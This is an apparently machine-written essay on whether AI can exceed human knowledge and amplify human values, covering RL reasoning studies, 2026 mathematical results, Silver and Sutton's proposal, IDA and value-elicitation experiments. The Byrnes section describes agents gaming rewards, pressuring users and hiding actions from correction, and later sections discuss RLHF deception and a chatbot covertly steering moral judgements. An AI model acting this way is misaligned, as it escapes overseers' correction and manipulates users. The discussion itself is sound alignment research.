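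Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models they were trained from overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematical problems, a base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. They also read the reasoning behind some of the rare successes and found most of it sound, so lucky guesses were not the main explanation. They concluded that the trained models' abilities are "bounded by the base model".

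An invented example with two problems shows how a model can improve and fall behind at the same time.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Other tests support this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), engineers gave a model 64 attempts at each of 30 problems. It solved 20 before training and 19 after. The engineers cancelled a longer training run because of this result, though they had not tested the training methods with the strongest claims to add new abilities.

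Yang (2026) argues in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that much of the evidence that starting models overtake trained ones is weaker than it looks. At the usual limits on answer length, only one of nine public models showed a statistically supported crossover, and only narrowly. The limits can create or hide the effect, because starting models write longer answers and are cut off more often. With a generous limit and 1,060 new problems, two small models fell behind their starting models, but two larger ones did not.

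Where the effect was real, Yang traced it to the 2 to 3% of problems on which training had made the model settle on a wrong answer. Most hard problems had become easier for the model. The starting model succeeded on 14 of 128 attempts at each of two competition problems. After training, it succeeded on 105 attempts at one and none at the other. Yang also trained four versions of another small model and allowed up to 4,096 attempts per problem. All four fell behind the starting model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind.

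None of these tests can show whether a model has built a method it didn't have before, because nobody knows everything that a pretrained model has learned. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a model from scratch on an artificial language. The model learned to rewrite strings of letters by applying one rule at a time. One rule might turn *ae* into *c*, and another *bc* into *a*. It then went through reinforcement learning, where it earned a reward only if it reduced a long string to the right single letter. The harder strings needed more steps than its output limit allowed.

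The trained model began to combine rules, for instance by rewriting *bae* directly as *a*. Its earlier training had included no such shortcuts. On the 32 hardest test problems, the starting model found no solution in 1,024 attempts at each, whereas the trained model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate its own successful attempts, it improved faster at first but then stalled, and many of its shortcuts were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result with an openly available language model that had to simplify logic circuits.

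*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) likewise reports that a model trained in stages solved every problem in an artificial family designed to need new strategies. On more ordinary tasks, *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged training improved a small model by 54.8% on logic puzzles but by only 14.7% in mathematics. Prolonged training doesn't always widen the range of problems a model can solve, however, since one of the two small models that fell behind in Yang's test had also been trained this way.

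A little outside help can make training much more effective. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that standard training lowered the share of problems a model solved within 256 attempts by half a percentage point. They then repeatedly picked about 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability, showed it a teacher's solutions and resumed the training. This raised the share to 9.8 points above the starting model's. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen worked examples of two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts through reinforcement learning. Without those examples it made no progress, although it could do every part separately.

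Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the two sides have been studying models in different states. If a model already produces full solutions sometimes, training makes them more frequent. If it can carry out each step but not combine the steps, training may teach it to do so, provided it finds a full solution at least occasionally. If it can't carry out the steps, it needs other training first. This account explains most of the conflicting results, though Qu has tested it only on artificial tasks with three small models.

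Even if later training only brings out what a pretrained model could already produce, the results can include things people don't yet know. A pretrained model assigns some probability to every possible text, including correct proofs that nobody has written. If later training makes such a proof likely enough to appear, people learn something new.

### Two mathematical results from 2026

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A grid of ten rows of ten, with neighbours one unit apart, has 100 points and 180 such pairs. Some other spacings give more pairs in large grids, because many different diagonals can have length one. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. More exactly, for any positive ε, it stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

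An internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). This means that for some fixed ε, there are arbitrarily large sets of points with more pairs than Erdős thought possible.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using polynomials, which are formulas built by adding and multiplying. One such rule turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²), and subtracting x² undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point, and for this rule it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, other polynomials can undo the rule.

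By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false for lists of three or more numbers. Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Anyone can check such an example by calculating the determinant and then finding two different lists that the rule turns into the same list, since no reverse rule could then recover both originals.

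Tao's two remarks together explain how a machine can go beyond people without people having to trust it. The example was very hard to find but is easy to check. The remarks also make it implausible that the model succeeded only by trying a huge number of formulas, though they don't show which stage of its training made the difference.

These results are the strongest evidence against the claim that AI can tell people only what they already know. Nobody knew either answer, and Erdős had expected the opposite of what the model proved. Both answers followed from axioms that people had written down, but that doesn't mean people already knew them. Frege wrote down his laws without knowing that they led to a contradiction.

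People still contributed a great deal. They had posed both questions and decided they were worth answering, and the models had learned from centuries of human mathematics. People also verified the proof about unit distances. Above all, the standard for success came from people. Mathematicians want to know whether a conjecture is true even when the answer disappoints them, so a disproof gives them what they value.

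This case supports the amplifier claim, since a more capable system produced more of something people care about. But mathematics is unusually favourable to the claim, because passing the check is almost the same as succeeding. The mathematicians wanted a correct proof, whereas few people want a low reading on a heart monitor for its own sake.

### Silver and Sutton's "Era of Experience"

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, told an audience in Heidelberg that supplying knowledge humans already have "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", as Physics World reported. For Silver, that question is how a machine can learn for itself to solve problems. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed extending this kind of learning from games and proofs to everyday life.

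In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton object that most training of language models relies on "human prejudgement". For example, an expert rates a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it. An agent that learns this way can't discover strategies that its raters underrate. Learning from human thought has a similar limit. An agent trained on what people believed 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and it would have needed to interact with the world to correct this.

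Silver and Sutton would instead use *grounded* rewards, which measure the effects of an action. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep, and an agent meant to limit global warming could learn from carbon dioxide levels. Human reports can also be grounded if they describe a consequence, as when someone eats a cake and says whether it was tasty. An expert who only approves the recipe is prejudging it. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof as an early success. This DeepMind system started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

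Pursuing one fixed signal would not make an agent useful to everyone, so users would guide which signals count. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network might build a reward such as

reward = w₁ × hours of sleep + w₂ × steps taken − w₃ × resting heart rate

The user reports how satisfied they are, and a second learning process adjusts the weights to raise that satisfaction. Meanwhile, the agent learns to raise the reward itself. In terms of the wing example, the options and most of the signal would come from something other than human judgement, but the user would still set the standard.

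Silver and Sutton think this could make agents safer in one respect, because people could correct a bad reward step by step. If an agent started making too many paperclips, people's concern would change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when someone games the system. They acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene in such agents' actions, and that systems which no longer think in human terms may be harder to interpret.

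### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that future AI will probably learn this way but argues that the plan for controlling it would fail. Byrnes studies how to give such agents good motives and says nobody yet knows how.

Part of the objection is that an agent can raise each of these signals in ways the user would hate. It could attach a fitness tracker to a paint shaker, force the user to exercise under threat, or bribe whoever marks the user's Spanish exam. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward would give the agent a reason to pressure the user into reporting satisfaction, much as Bill Hibbard's machines would have had a reason to alter people's faces. Replacing raters with instruments removes some opportunities for reward hacking, because instruments can't be flattered, but it creates others.

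Byrnes argues that adjusting the weights doesn't help if every available combination leads to disaster when an agent pursues it hard enough. Byrnes compares the set of possible rewards to a "100-dimensional snake pit", in which a clever method of choosing where to stand is no use. The argument is sound if every combination is that bad. The examples show that maximizing simple formulas leads to terrible results, but they don't prove that the same is true of every reward a network could learn.

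Silver and Sutton could answer that a user would notice the paint shaker on the first day and complain. Developers deal with most faults this way now, by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time and to keep producing impressive and profitable systems. But an agent that is good enough at planning will foresee correction as an obstacle and may hide what it is doing until nobody can stop it. The proposal relies on people's concern to correct the agent, so it would not correct actions that the agent conceals.

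The agent may also come to want something other than its reward. The reward arrives only after the agent has acted, so it has to judge a new plan by what it has learned to regard as promising. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would be intensely rewarding. Refusing is good judgement from the person's point of view, but someone who had designed the person to seek that reward would consider it a failure of control.

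Byrnes accepts that rewarding an agent only for what happens in the next hour would reduce these dangers, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. In the later essay *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes adds that such failures will become a serious problem again because developers must write rewards in code, not ordinary language. A reward could include a language model that understands ordinary language, but Byrnes had earlier replied to similar ideas that they change how agents game the reward without stopping them from doing so.

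### Whether better search leads to better ends

Silver and Sutton want users to keep control of the standard, but Byrnes doubts that users would keep it. Philosophers disagree about what would happen to a system's goals as it became better at reasoning. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) traces the disagreement to the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant.

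Humeans hold that a belief is mistaken if it doesn't fit the world, while a desire is only unsatisfied. Learning more can therefore show someone how to get what they want, but not that they were wrong to want it. A commenter on the post objected that facts do change desires, since someone who wants a glass of gin will put it down on learning that it contains petrol. But that person still wants gin, and has changed only their choice of means. On this view, better search improves a system's means without changing its final ends, as it did in AlphaZero.

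The Humean answer preserves more of the reflection claim than any other. The origin thesis, that everything in a system came from people, still holds for the system's ends, though not for what it discovers. The user thesis holds for ends that users set. The content thesis fails for knowledge, and holds for desires only where people generally share the system's ends. The amplification thesis, that more capability brings more of what people value, holds if whoever set the ends got them right, but nothing in Hume suggests that they will.

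Kantians, as the post describes them, think that only some things are worth wanting and that knowledge should bring the desires of rational beings closer together. Moral realists believe there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. On either view, a better reasoner might correct human goals, much as OpenAI's model corrected Erdős. Prinzing's *Friendly superintelligent AI* recounts an argument from moral progress. Slavery was widespread two hundred years ago, and some of today's moral opinions may look just as barbarous to later generations. Prinzing also imagines a religious zealot who converts people by force for their own good. The zealot may mean well but has false beliefs about well-being, and Prinzing expects a superintelligence's beliefs to be better informed.

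Ethics has no equivalent of a proof checker. If a system produced the claim that people are wrong to care more about their own children than about strangers' children, people could test it only against their existing moral judgement, which the claim implies is faulty. They might be unable to tell a real correction from a malfunction.

If the realist answer is right, the origin thesis fails for ends, because the system gets its corrected ends from reasoning rather than from people. The content and user theses fail wherever people are mistaken about what matters. The amplification thesis survives if people would accept the corrections on reflection, since a reliable amplifier has to follow the ranking they would reach on reflection rather than their present one. But the correct ends might not favour people. As Oxford University Press's post points out, machines designed to be friendly to humans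 might come to believe that humans don't matter. If that belief were true, a system could have the correct ends and still destroy what people value.

### The evolutionary debunking argument

Some philosophers argue that human moral feelings have little authority because evolution produced them. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates this with an example adapted from Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

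According to the debunking argument, natural selection shaped people's moral beliefs regardless of whether those beliefs were true. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants, and this would have happened whether or not parents have a duty to care for them. Sharon Street argues that there is no reason to think that knowing moral truths helped anyone to reproduce. So if moral truths are independent of people's attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led people to them.

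In its most ambitious form, the argument discredits every value people might use to choose better ones. It therefore gives no reason to prefer the values of a machine that departs from human values, even if the machine departs only from the effects of the pill. More limited versions target particular values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines the authority of self-interest but not of impartial concern for everyone.

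Critics including Guy Kahane and Selim Berker object that the argument would also discredit many other beliefs. Evolution shaped how people see and reason, and they rely on both when they study evolution. Defenders can answer that accurate eyesight helped people survive, for example by letting them avoid cliff edges, while accurate moral beliefs gave no such advantage. This answer is reasonable for eyesight but less clearly so for abstract reasoning, which the debunking argument itself depends on. Dale and Saad add that when an argument attacks a very large part of what people believe, it may be more sensible to reject the argument than those beliefs.

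Street concludes instead that moral facts depend on people's attitudes. If so, there is no independent moral truth for evolution to have misled people about, just as nobody thinks it could have misled them about the true rules of etiquette. On this view, a machine could correct people only by showing them what follows from their existing attitudes. Dale and Saad reply that Street's view is itself a claim about the nature of morality, and that evolution could have misled people about that too.

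The debunking argument applies at least as strongly to a machine as to people. A language model learned its moral opinions from the writing of people whose own moral beliefs the argument calls into question. Later training selects it for pleasing raters or passing tests, and neither process favours true moral beliefs as such. People would therefore need some further reason to think that a machine with unfamiliar values had found better ones.

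### Ends that are neither human nor correct

A system might also acquire goals that nobody gave it and that no moral truth supports. Byrnes expects this of agents that learn almost entirely by trial and error. Such an agent could understand people very well without caring about them. Byrnes imagines watching a man, Ahmed, queue for an ice cream and get one. The observer learns what Ahmed wants and how to get ice cream, but this is a reason to queue only if the observer already wants ice cream. Most people would also feel some pull to do as others do, which Byrnes attributes to inborn social drives that nobody yet knows how to build into a reward.

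This view is compatible with Hume's because it attributes a system's wrong ends to training, not to later reasoning. It implies that the four theses are mostly false. The origin thesis holds for the system's parts, since people built it and chose its reward, but not for its aims. The content thesis fails for desires as well as knowledge. The system follows its users only as long as doing so serves its own ends, and greater capability gets it more of whatever it wants.

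Byrnes does not think this describes current language models. Pretraining turns text about how people behave into a tendency to behave similarly, so a model that seems kind has probably inherited something from kind people. Byrnes regards this as real but limited evidence in favour of today's models. The protection weakens as more of a system's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, the method Silver and Sutton expect to take AI beyond human knowledge.

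The mathematical results can't show what kind of goals a system has. A model would have had reason to produce the same disproof of Erdős's conjecture whether it cared about mathematics, wanted to please its developers or cared only about passing the check.

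## Building a system to amplify values on purpose

Developers might be able to design an AI system that reliably amplifies human values, although human input alone does not make a system do this. The system would have to achieve more than people can now, and its design would have to keep the results close to what people value. To keep them close, existing proposals rely on a user's own behaviour, a person's judgement, or the conclusions people reach when they reflect.

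### Predicting what the user would have done

Developers train chatbots to behave as helpful assistants with a personality and goals of their own, and nobody can be sure that those goals match the user's. The forum post *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* proposes training a model to predict what the user would have produced with more time, energy or resources. For example, a user could get the Civil War essay they would have written after several hours of research, or the Thai restaurant booking they would have made after choosing carefully.

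"More resources" can mean several things. The post works through them with the example of a user who wants a piece of fiction:

1. The user works alone for a few hours. This could easily happen, so there is a fact about what the user would write.
2. The user works alone for a year. This could happen in theory but probably never will. For some tasks it hardly makes sense, since nobody knows what a year's work on one email to a manager would look like.
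3. The user also has money. With $1,000 they might take a writing class and hire an editor, and with $1 million they might have a film made. The model now has to predict the people they hire, some of whom may have other aims or deceive their employer.
4. The user has only an assistant, who does all the work for free out of apparent kindness. This is how the post describes today's chatbots. No such person existed before the chatbots did, so nothing determines how the assistant would behave in a new situation.

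The post considers the simplest version the safest because the prediction has something real to match. Ordinary autocomplete works this way, and even a perfect autocomplete would write something malicious only if the user were about to. But this also limits performance, because a perfect prediction of what an amateur would write in an afternoon is an amateur's story, however long the model trains. To get anything better, developers have to move down the list to versions where it is less and less clear what a correct prediction would be.

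Reinforcement learning weakens the guarantee further because it rewards high scores instead of matching the user. If raters like happy endings, the model will learn to write happy endings that this user would never have written. The post's author would rather avoid the method, but guesses that if developers have to use it, a model that starts by predicting the user would take longer to begin reward hacking, since users don't scheme against themselves.

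The rule that RLHF follows under ideal conditions gives this guess some support. Suppose the starting model gives a deceptive answer one time in a million, and that answer scores 7 points more than an honest one. If the training strength, β, is 1, the trained model deceives about one time in 900. If β is 2, it deceives more than half the time, so a good starting point delays the problem but doesn't prevent it.

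The proposal also amplifies a user's conduct, which may differ from the user's values. For example, it would help a person who pads their expenses to pad them more carefully. The method is also at an early stage. The author drafted the post by getting Claude Opus 4 to drop its assistant style and continue from the author's notes and earlier writing. The draft sounded more like the author than usual, though it needed significant edits. A commenter asked whether the model had really stopped acting as an assistant or was only pretending to.

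### Iterated distillation and amplification

A second approach starts from a person's judgement and tries to extend it to questions too large for anyone to answer alone. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, gave the example of comparing two designs for a city's transport system. Their method, known as iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), works as follows:

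1. A person takes a question and breaks it into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost and which residents it would serve badly.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions, and the person combines the answers. This is the amplification step.
3. Developers train the model to give, by itself, the answer that the person and the copies reached together. This is the distillation step.
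4. The improved model replaces the old copies, and the person moves on to harder questions.

At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only what the person can work out unaided. It then helps the person answer slightly harder questions, learns those answers, and the process repeats. If the person always splits a question into ten smaller ones for the model, the model imitates one person after the first round, 11 after the second, 111 after the third and 1,111 after the fourth. OpenAI described the intended result as a fully automated system that can solve highly composite tasks.

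AlphaZero also learned by imitating an improved version of itself, but the rules of the game determined who had won. IDA has no such outside standard, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the person divides questions and combines answers. Doing so involves value judgements, such as whether a lower cost justifies longer journeys for some residents. Christiano and colleagues hoped that the model would learn these judgements along with the skill.

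They tested the method on five artificial problems. In one of them, a table sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model has to predict where an item ends up after up to 63 moves. The system divides the question of where 20 moves lead into where the first 10 lead and where 10 more lead from there. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

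A fixed program, rather than a person, divided the problems in these tests. The paper acknowledges that the results don't show whether people can divide real questions in this way. None of the problems involved a value judgement. The experiments show that the cycle of amplification and training can work when someone already knows how to divide the task.

### Lost context and compounding error

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the main objections in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky imagines the system as a huge office in which each person works for one day, answers a small question and never sees the whole. People can apply their good judgement only to what they understand. A chemist who explains how to make a compound dissolve faster can't tell whether the result will be a medicine or a poison.

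Yudkowsky compares this to John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but produces Chinese replies by following written rules. If the replies order a meal, the man's taste in food doesn't affect the order. Yudkowsky also doubts that such an office could think well. Its workers might start the day knowing arithmetic and end it knowing algebra, but it is hard to see how they could invent a technique that requires advanced calculus.

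Christiano agreed that combining well-meaning parts does not guarantee a well-meaning whole. He argued that systems go wrong because of particular optimisation pressures, so developers should start with weak models that are free of such pressures and combine them without adding any. Whether this is possible depends on how far people can divide thinking into small pieces, which he wanted to settle with experiments on concrete tasks. Giving each worker more background would help the chemist, but a question that requires all the background is no longer small.

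Errors can also build up over rounds. Christiano and colleagues found that the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than the model was at the level below, because each right answer depended on several others. Suppose every answer needs two correct smaller answers, and training loses another 1% of accuracy each time. A model that starts at 99% accuracy would fall to 93% after two rounds and 53% after five. Real training can do better because the model keeps improving on the easier levels.

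The person can also ask several copies of the model the same question and take the majority answer. If three copies are each right 99% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority will be wrong only 0.03% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote can't correct shared mistakes, just as adding raters can't correct a bias they all share, and the next model will learn those mistakes too.

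Yudkowsky was more positive about imitation. An exact copy of a good person would share that person's values, and training it would not involve maximising anyone's approval. But he expected real imitations to be inexact, and one can pass for a person in conversation while differing in ways nobody can detect. His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube while secretly using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. A test can easily confirm that the program solves the cube, but not that it does nothing else.

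Christiano did not think perfect imitation was plausible either. He proposed that a stronger system inspect the weaker one's internal workings for hidden effects, and that developers search for situations in which it would behave badly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of IDA in which the person, helped by copies of the model, checks the model whenever training changes it. A comment on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) calls safe distillation the hardest challenge for the approach. IDA therefore needs a reliable way of checking models, which is much of what developers hoped it would provide.

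### From extrapolated volition to reflective dialogue

IDA extends the judgement people have now, including its faults. In 2004 Yudkowsky had proposed a more ambitious target, *coherent extrapolated volition*. A superintelligent system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act only where those wishes agreed. For example, if someone asks for box A because they think it contains a diamond that is actually in box B, the system should conclude that they would want box B.

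This proposal is close to the definition of a reliable amplifier, but nobody has a procedure for carrying it out. Two people who start with the same values might reach different conclusions because they met the same arguments in a different order, and nothing determines which order is right. Nobody could check the system's prediction either, because the wiser humanity whose wishes it predicts doesn't exist. Yudkowsky did not recommend the proposal for a first attempt at a powerful system.

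A more modest method is to help actual people reflect before fitting a reward to their answers. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that does this through conversation. They asked 21 people at the University of Waterloo to judge whether a character in a simple computer world was behaving respectfully as it collected apples. The world was a grid of four orchards, each belonging to a different character.

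The system first sorted recordings of the character's behaviour into groups and showed the participant a typical example from each. The participant said whether the behaviour was respectful and why. A language model, GPT-3.5, then guessed which features the participant was relying on and suggested others to consider. Participants could revise their earlier answers in response. Next, the system asked about the case it was least sure of, using the measure

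uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

which is 0.1 when the model gives the two labels 95% and 5%, and 0.9 when it gives them 55% and 45%. Finally, the language model judged new cases with the whole conversation in front of it, so the conversation took the place of a trained reward model.

These judgements matched the participants' own 68% of the time, adjusted so that guessing would score 50%. A similar system without the reflective conversation scored 59%. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should harm when it could not avoid an accident, and the scores were 65% with the conversation and 53% without it. The conversations took 16 to 18 minutes on average.

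The approach worked best where people disagreed. Participants used 12 different features to define respect, and only one pair used exactly the same set. A small neural network trained on everyone's labels scored 48%, no better than guessing. People agreed more about the car, where a network trained on everyone's labels reached 77%, well ahead of the conversational system.

The scores could have risen after reflection because the system captured people's views more accurately, because people had moved towards its suggestions, or both. Participants labelled the test cases after the conversation, and Blair and colleagues report that the system's suggestions shaped some people's definitions of respect. The studies also tested only how well the reward matched people's judgements, not what an agent would do if developers trained it hard on a reward that is wrong about a third of the time.

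### An AI's portrait of 20 people's values

People reveal some of their values in ordinary conversation without being asked. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat for about a month with Day, an AI companion built on Claude Sonnet 4. Day was instructed to talk like a curious friend, with no mention of values. Participants sent 159 messages on average and completed a 57-question survey on Schwartz's 19 basic values.

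In a two-hour interview, each participant examined what an AI had concluded about them. The AI first answered five questions as if it were the participant, including three that the participant would ask a potential friend. The participant rated each answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me") without knowing how the researchers had produced it.

| What the AI based its answers on | Wealth | Community or individual freedom | Participant's own questions |
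|---|---|---|---|
| The month of chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The survey | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Values opposite to the participant's | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

This is a small test of the skill that the amplifier proposal depends on, and the AI did fairly well. But answers based on random values scored near the middle of the scale, partly because some were so general that almost anyone could accept them.

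The AI also completed the values survey on each participant's behalf. It gave exactly the participant's answer 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Two people answering at random would match 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their own survey answers and five preferred the one based on the AI's. One of the five had misread some of the questions, and another said she tended to choose answers in the middle.

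By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, and seven thought that AI can have values. Yun and colleagues stress that they studied people's perceptions, which a fluent explanation can sway. The interviews also revealed several kinds of mistake:

- The AI took silence for indifference. One man had never talked to Day about his country's security, so the AI rated its importance to him as 2 out of 6. He had given it 5.
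- It read too much into small details. It cited another participant's cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he didn't care about wealth, and gave 2 where he had given 5.
- It missed connections that seemed obvious to the participant. A man who often talked about meditation rated caring for nature 6, but the AI gave it 2.
- It misjudged how strongly people felt. One participant enjoyed provoking interesting reactions from Day, and the AI took this as a desire for power over others.

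The man who cared about his country's security began to doubt his own answer after reading the AI's reasoning. Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, report that some other participants revised their view of themselves on the spot, and that several noticed themselves doing so. Some changes were real corrections, as with the misread questions. But if reading an explanation can lead people to agree with it, their agreement is poor evidence that the AI has understood them.

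Yun, Su and Wang warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of someone to steer them. They recommend that systems show the messages behind each conclusion, admit uncertainty and give reasons against their own interpretation. These features would make it easier for people to disagree, though the researchers did not test them.

### Whether there is a settled value to amplify

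Perfect knowledge of what someone wants might still not tell a system what to do. Wiener wrote that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. In the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) objects that desire is the wrong standard. A narcissist might still put himself first even if he reasoned perfectly and knew all the relevant facts about the world. Correcting people's factual mistakes therefore doesn't guarantee that their preferences will reflect anything of value.

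Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, is best known for her work on hard choices. Suppose a woman can't decide whether to become a teacher in her home town or a marine biologist abroad. An extra £500 a year for teaching probably wouldn't settle the matter, but it would if the two careers were exactly equally good for her. Chang concludes that the careers aren't equal and that neither is better, and calls such options *on a par*. The woman can give herself a reason to prefer one career by committing herself to it, and so help to determine what she values.

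A reward model can't represent this relation with a single score, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. If it scores teaching at 7.1 and biology at 7.0, a system that maximises the score will choose teaching every time, although the woman has no such preference. Until she commits to one, the system has no answer to predict. Chang proposes that AI systems leave genuinely hard choices to people and learn from how they respond, because making such choices is one way human values develop.

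Some philosophers think that one career is better, or that the two are equal, and that the woman just can't tell. The £500 test doesn't rule this out, because someone who can't tell which of two large jars holds more coins will still be unsure after adding one coin to the first. If these philosophers are right, a system might be able to find the answer for her. If Chang is right, a reliable amplifier is still possible, because it only has to preserve the part of the ranking that reflection settles. But it would have to recognise where that part ends. An agent that handles someone's affairs for a year may make thousands of small choices, and it can't ask about every one that might be hard.

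Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, argues that preferences are evidence about how AI should behave but cannot be the final standard. Preferences may rest on false information or change with the wording of a question. People may also adapt them to oppression, as when a girl who has never had a chance to go to school doesn't ask to go. Even a large majority's support does not make it just to discriminate against a minority. Neuman concludes that alignment needs a procedure for evaluating preferences and settling conflicts between them.

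An amplifier is harder to test if it sometimes overrides people's stated preferences. Developers who follow those preferences can at least check whether they have succeeded. If they override a preference because it is misinformed or unjust, they need other evidence that they were right to do so. Neuman suggests that language models could help by comparing principles and pointing out inconsistent judgements, but warns that they may also produce polished compromises that hide disagreement.

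Other researchers doubt that people can state their values in advance. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers to keep a diary of moments when a language model's response didn't fit the situation. In workshops, the participants worked out which values had been at risk, such as research integrity and sustainability. They also imagined ways to respond, such as adjusting the model's behaviour with sliders or deliberately not using it.

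Arzberger and colleagues conclude that users should keep shaping a system's alignment as they use it. The participants only imagined their tools, so the workshops can't show how well this would work. People may also discover values they already had, as when someone realises how much they care about quiet only after a neighbour starts playing the drums. A system that asked about values only once, at the start, would miss those values too.

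### Systems that change the values they measure

A system that keeps learning about its users while serving them may also change them. *AI models inherently alter "human values"* gives the invented example of Gail, who starts watching YouTube with an interest in archery, crafts and ukulele covers of video-game music. An ideal recommender finds exactly the videos Gail likes. Three months later, Gail has joined an archery society, is training for a tournament and has grown tired of ukuleles. The recommender now serves Gail badly if it sticks to the original interests, but if it switches to the new ones, it is following interests that it helped to create.

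The post concludes that even a perfectly aligned system changes people's values. It accepts that a friend's recommendations also change them, but argues that a single model can have far more influence, especially when an institution such as a parole board lends it authority. The example doesn't show that the change is bad, since Gail may be delighted to have taken up archery.

Experiments show that a chatbot can change moral judgements as well as hobbies. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if a participant had rated an act above 5 on the nine-point scale, and for strictness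 if the rating was below 5. The participants also discussed four other acts with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot avoided moral questions | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The figures for strictness come from 26 people and the others from 47. The original changes lasted through the two weeks, and the further movement in that time was too small to be statistically significant. Participants rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them, though it is only indirect evidence.

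Some of the movement may also have happened without the chatbot's arguments, because people who give a very high or low rating often give a more moderate one when asked again, and the chatbot always argued in that direction. Ratings of the acts in the neutral conversations started near the middle of the scale, so they had less room to show this effect. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. The effects on how severely people wanted to punish the acts were weak and inconsistent, so the experiment shows a change in particular judgements more clearly than a change in underlying values.

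A chatbot that covertly argued about a basic income for eight weeks had almost no effect on voters, but it rarely got a chance to raise the subject. A system built to learn people's values would discuss them all the time. Its developers could train it to persuade people by accident. Suppose they reward it for correctly predicting a user's answer. If it predicts 2 and the user would say 5, it can earn the reward by correcting its prediction or by talking the user down to 2.

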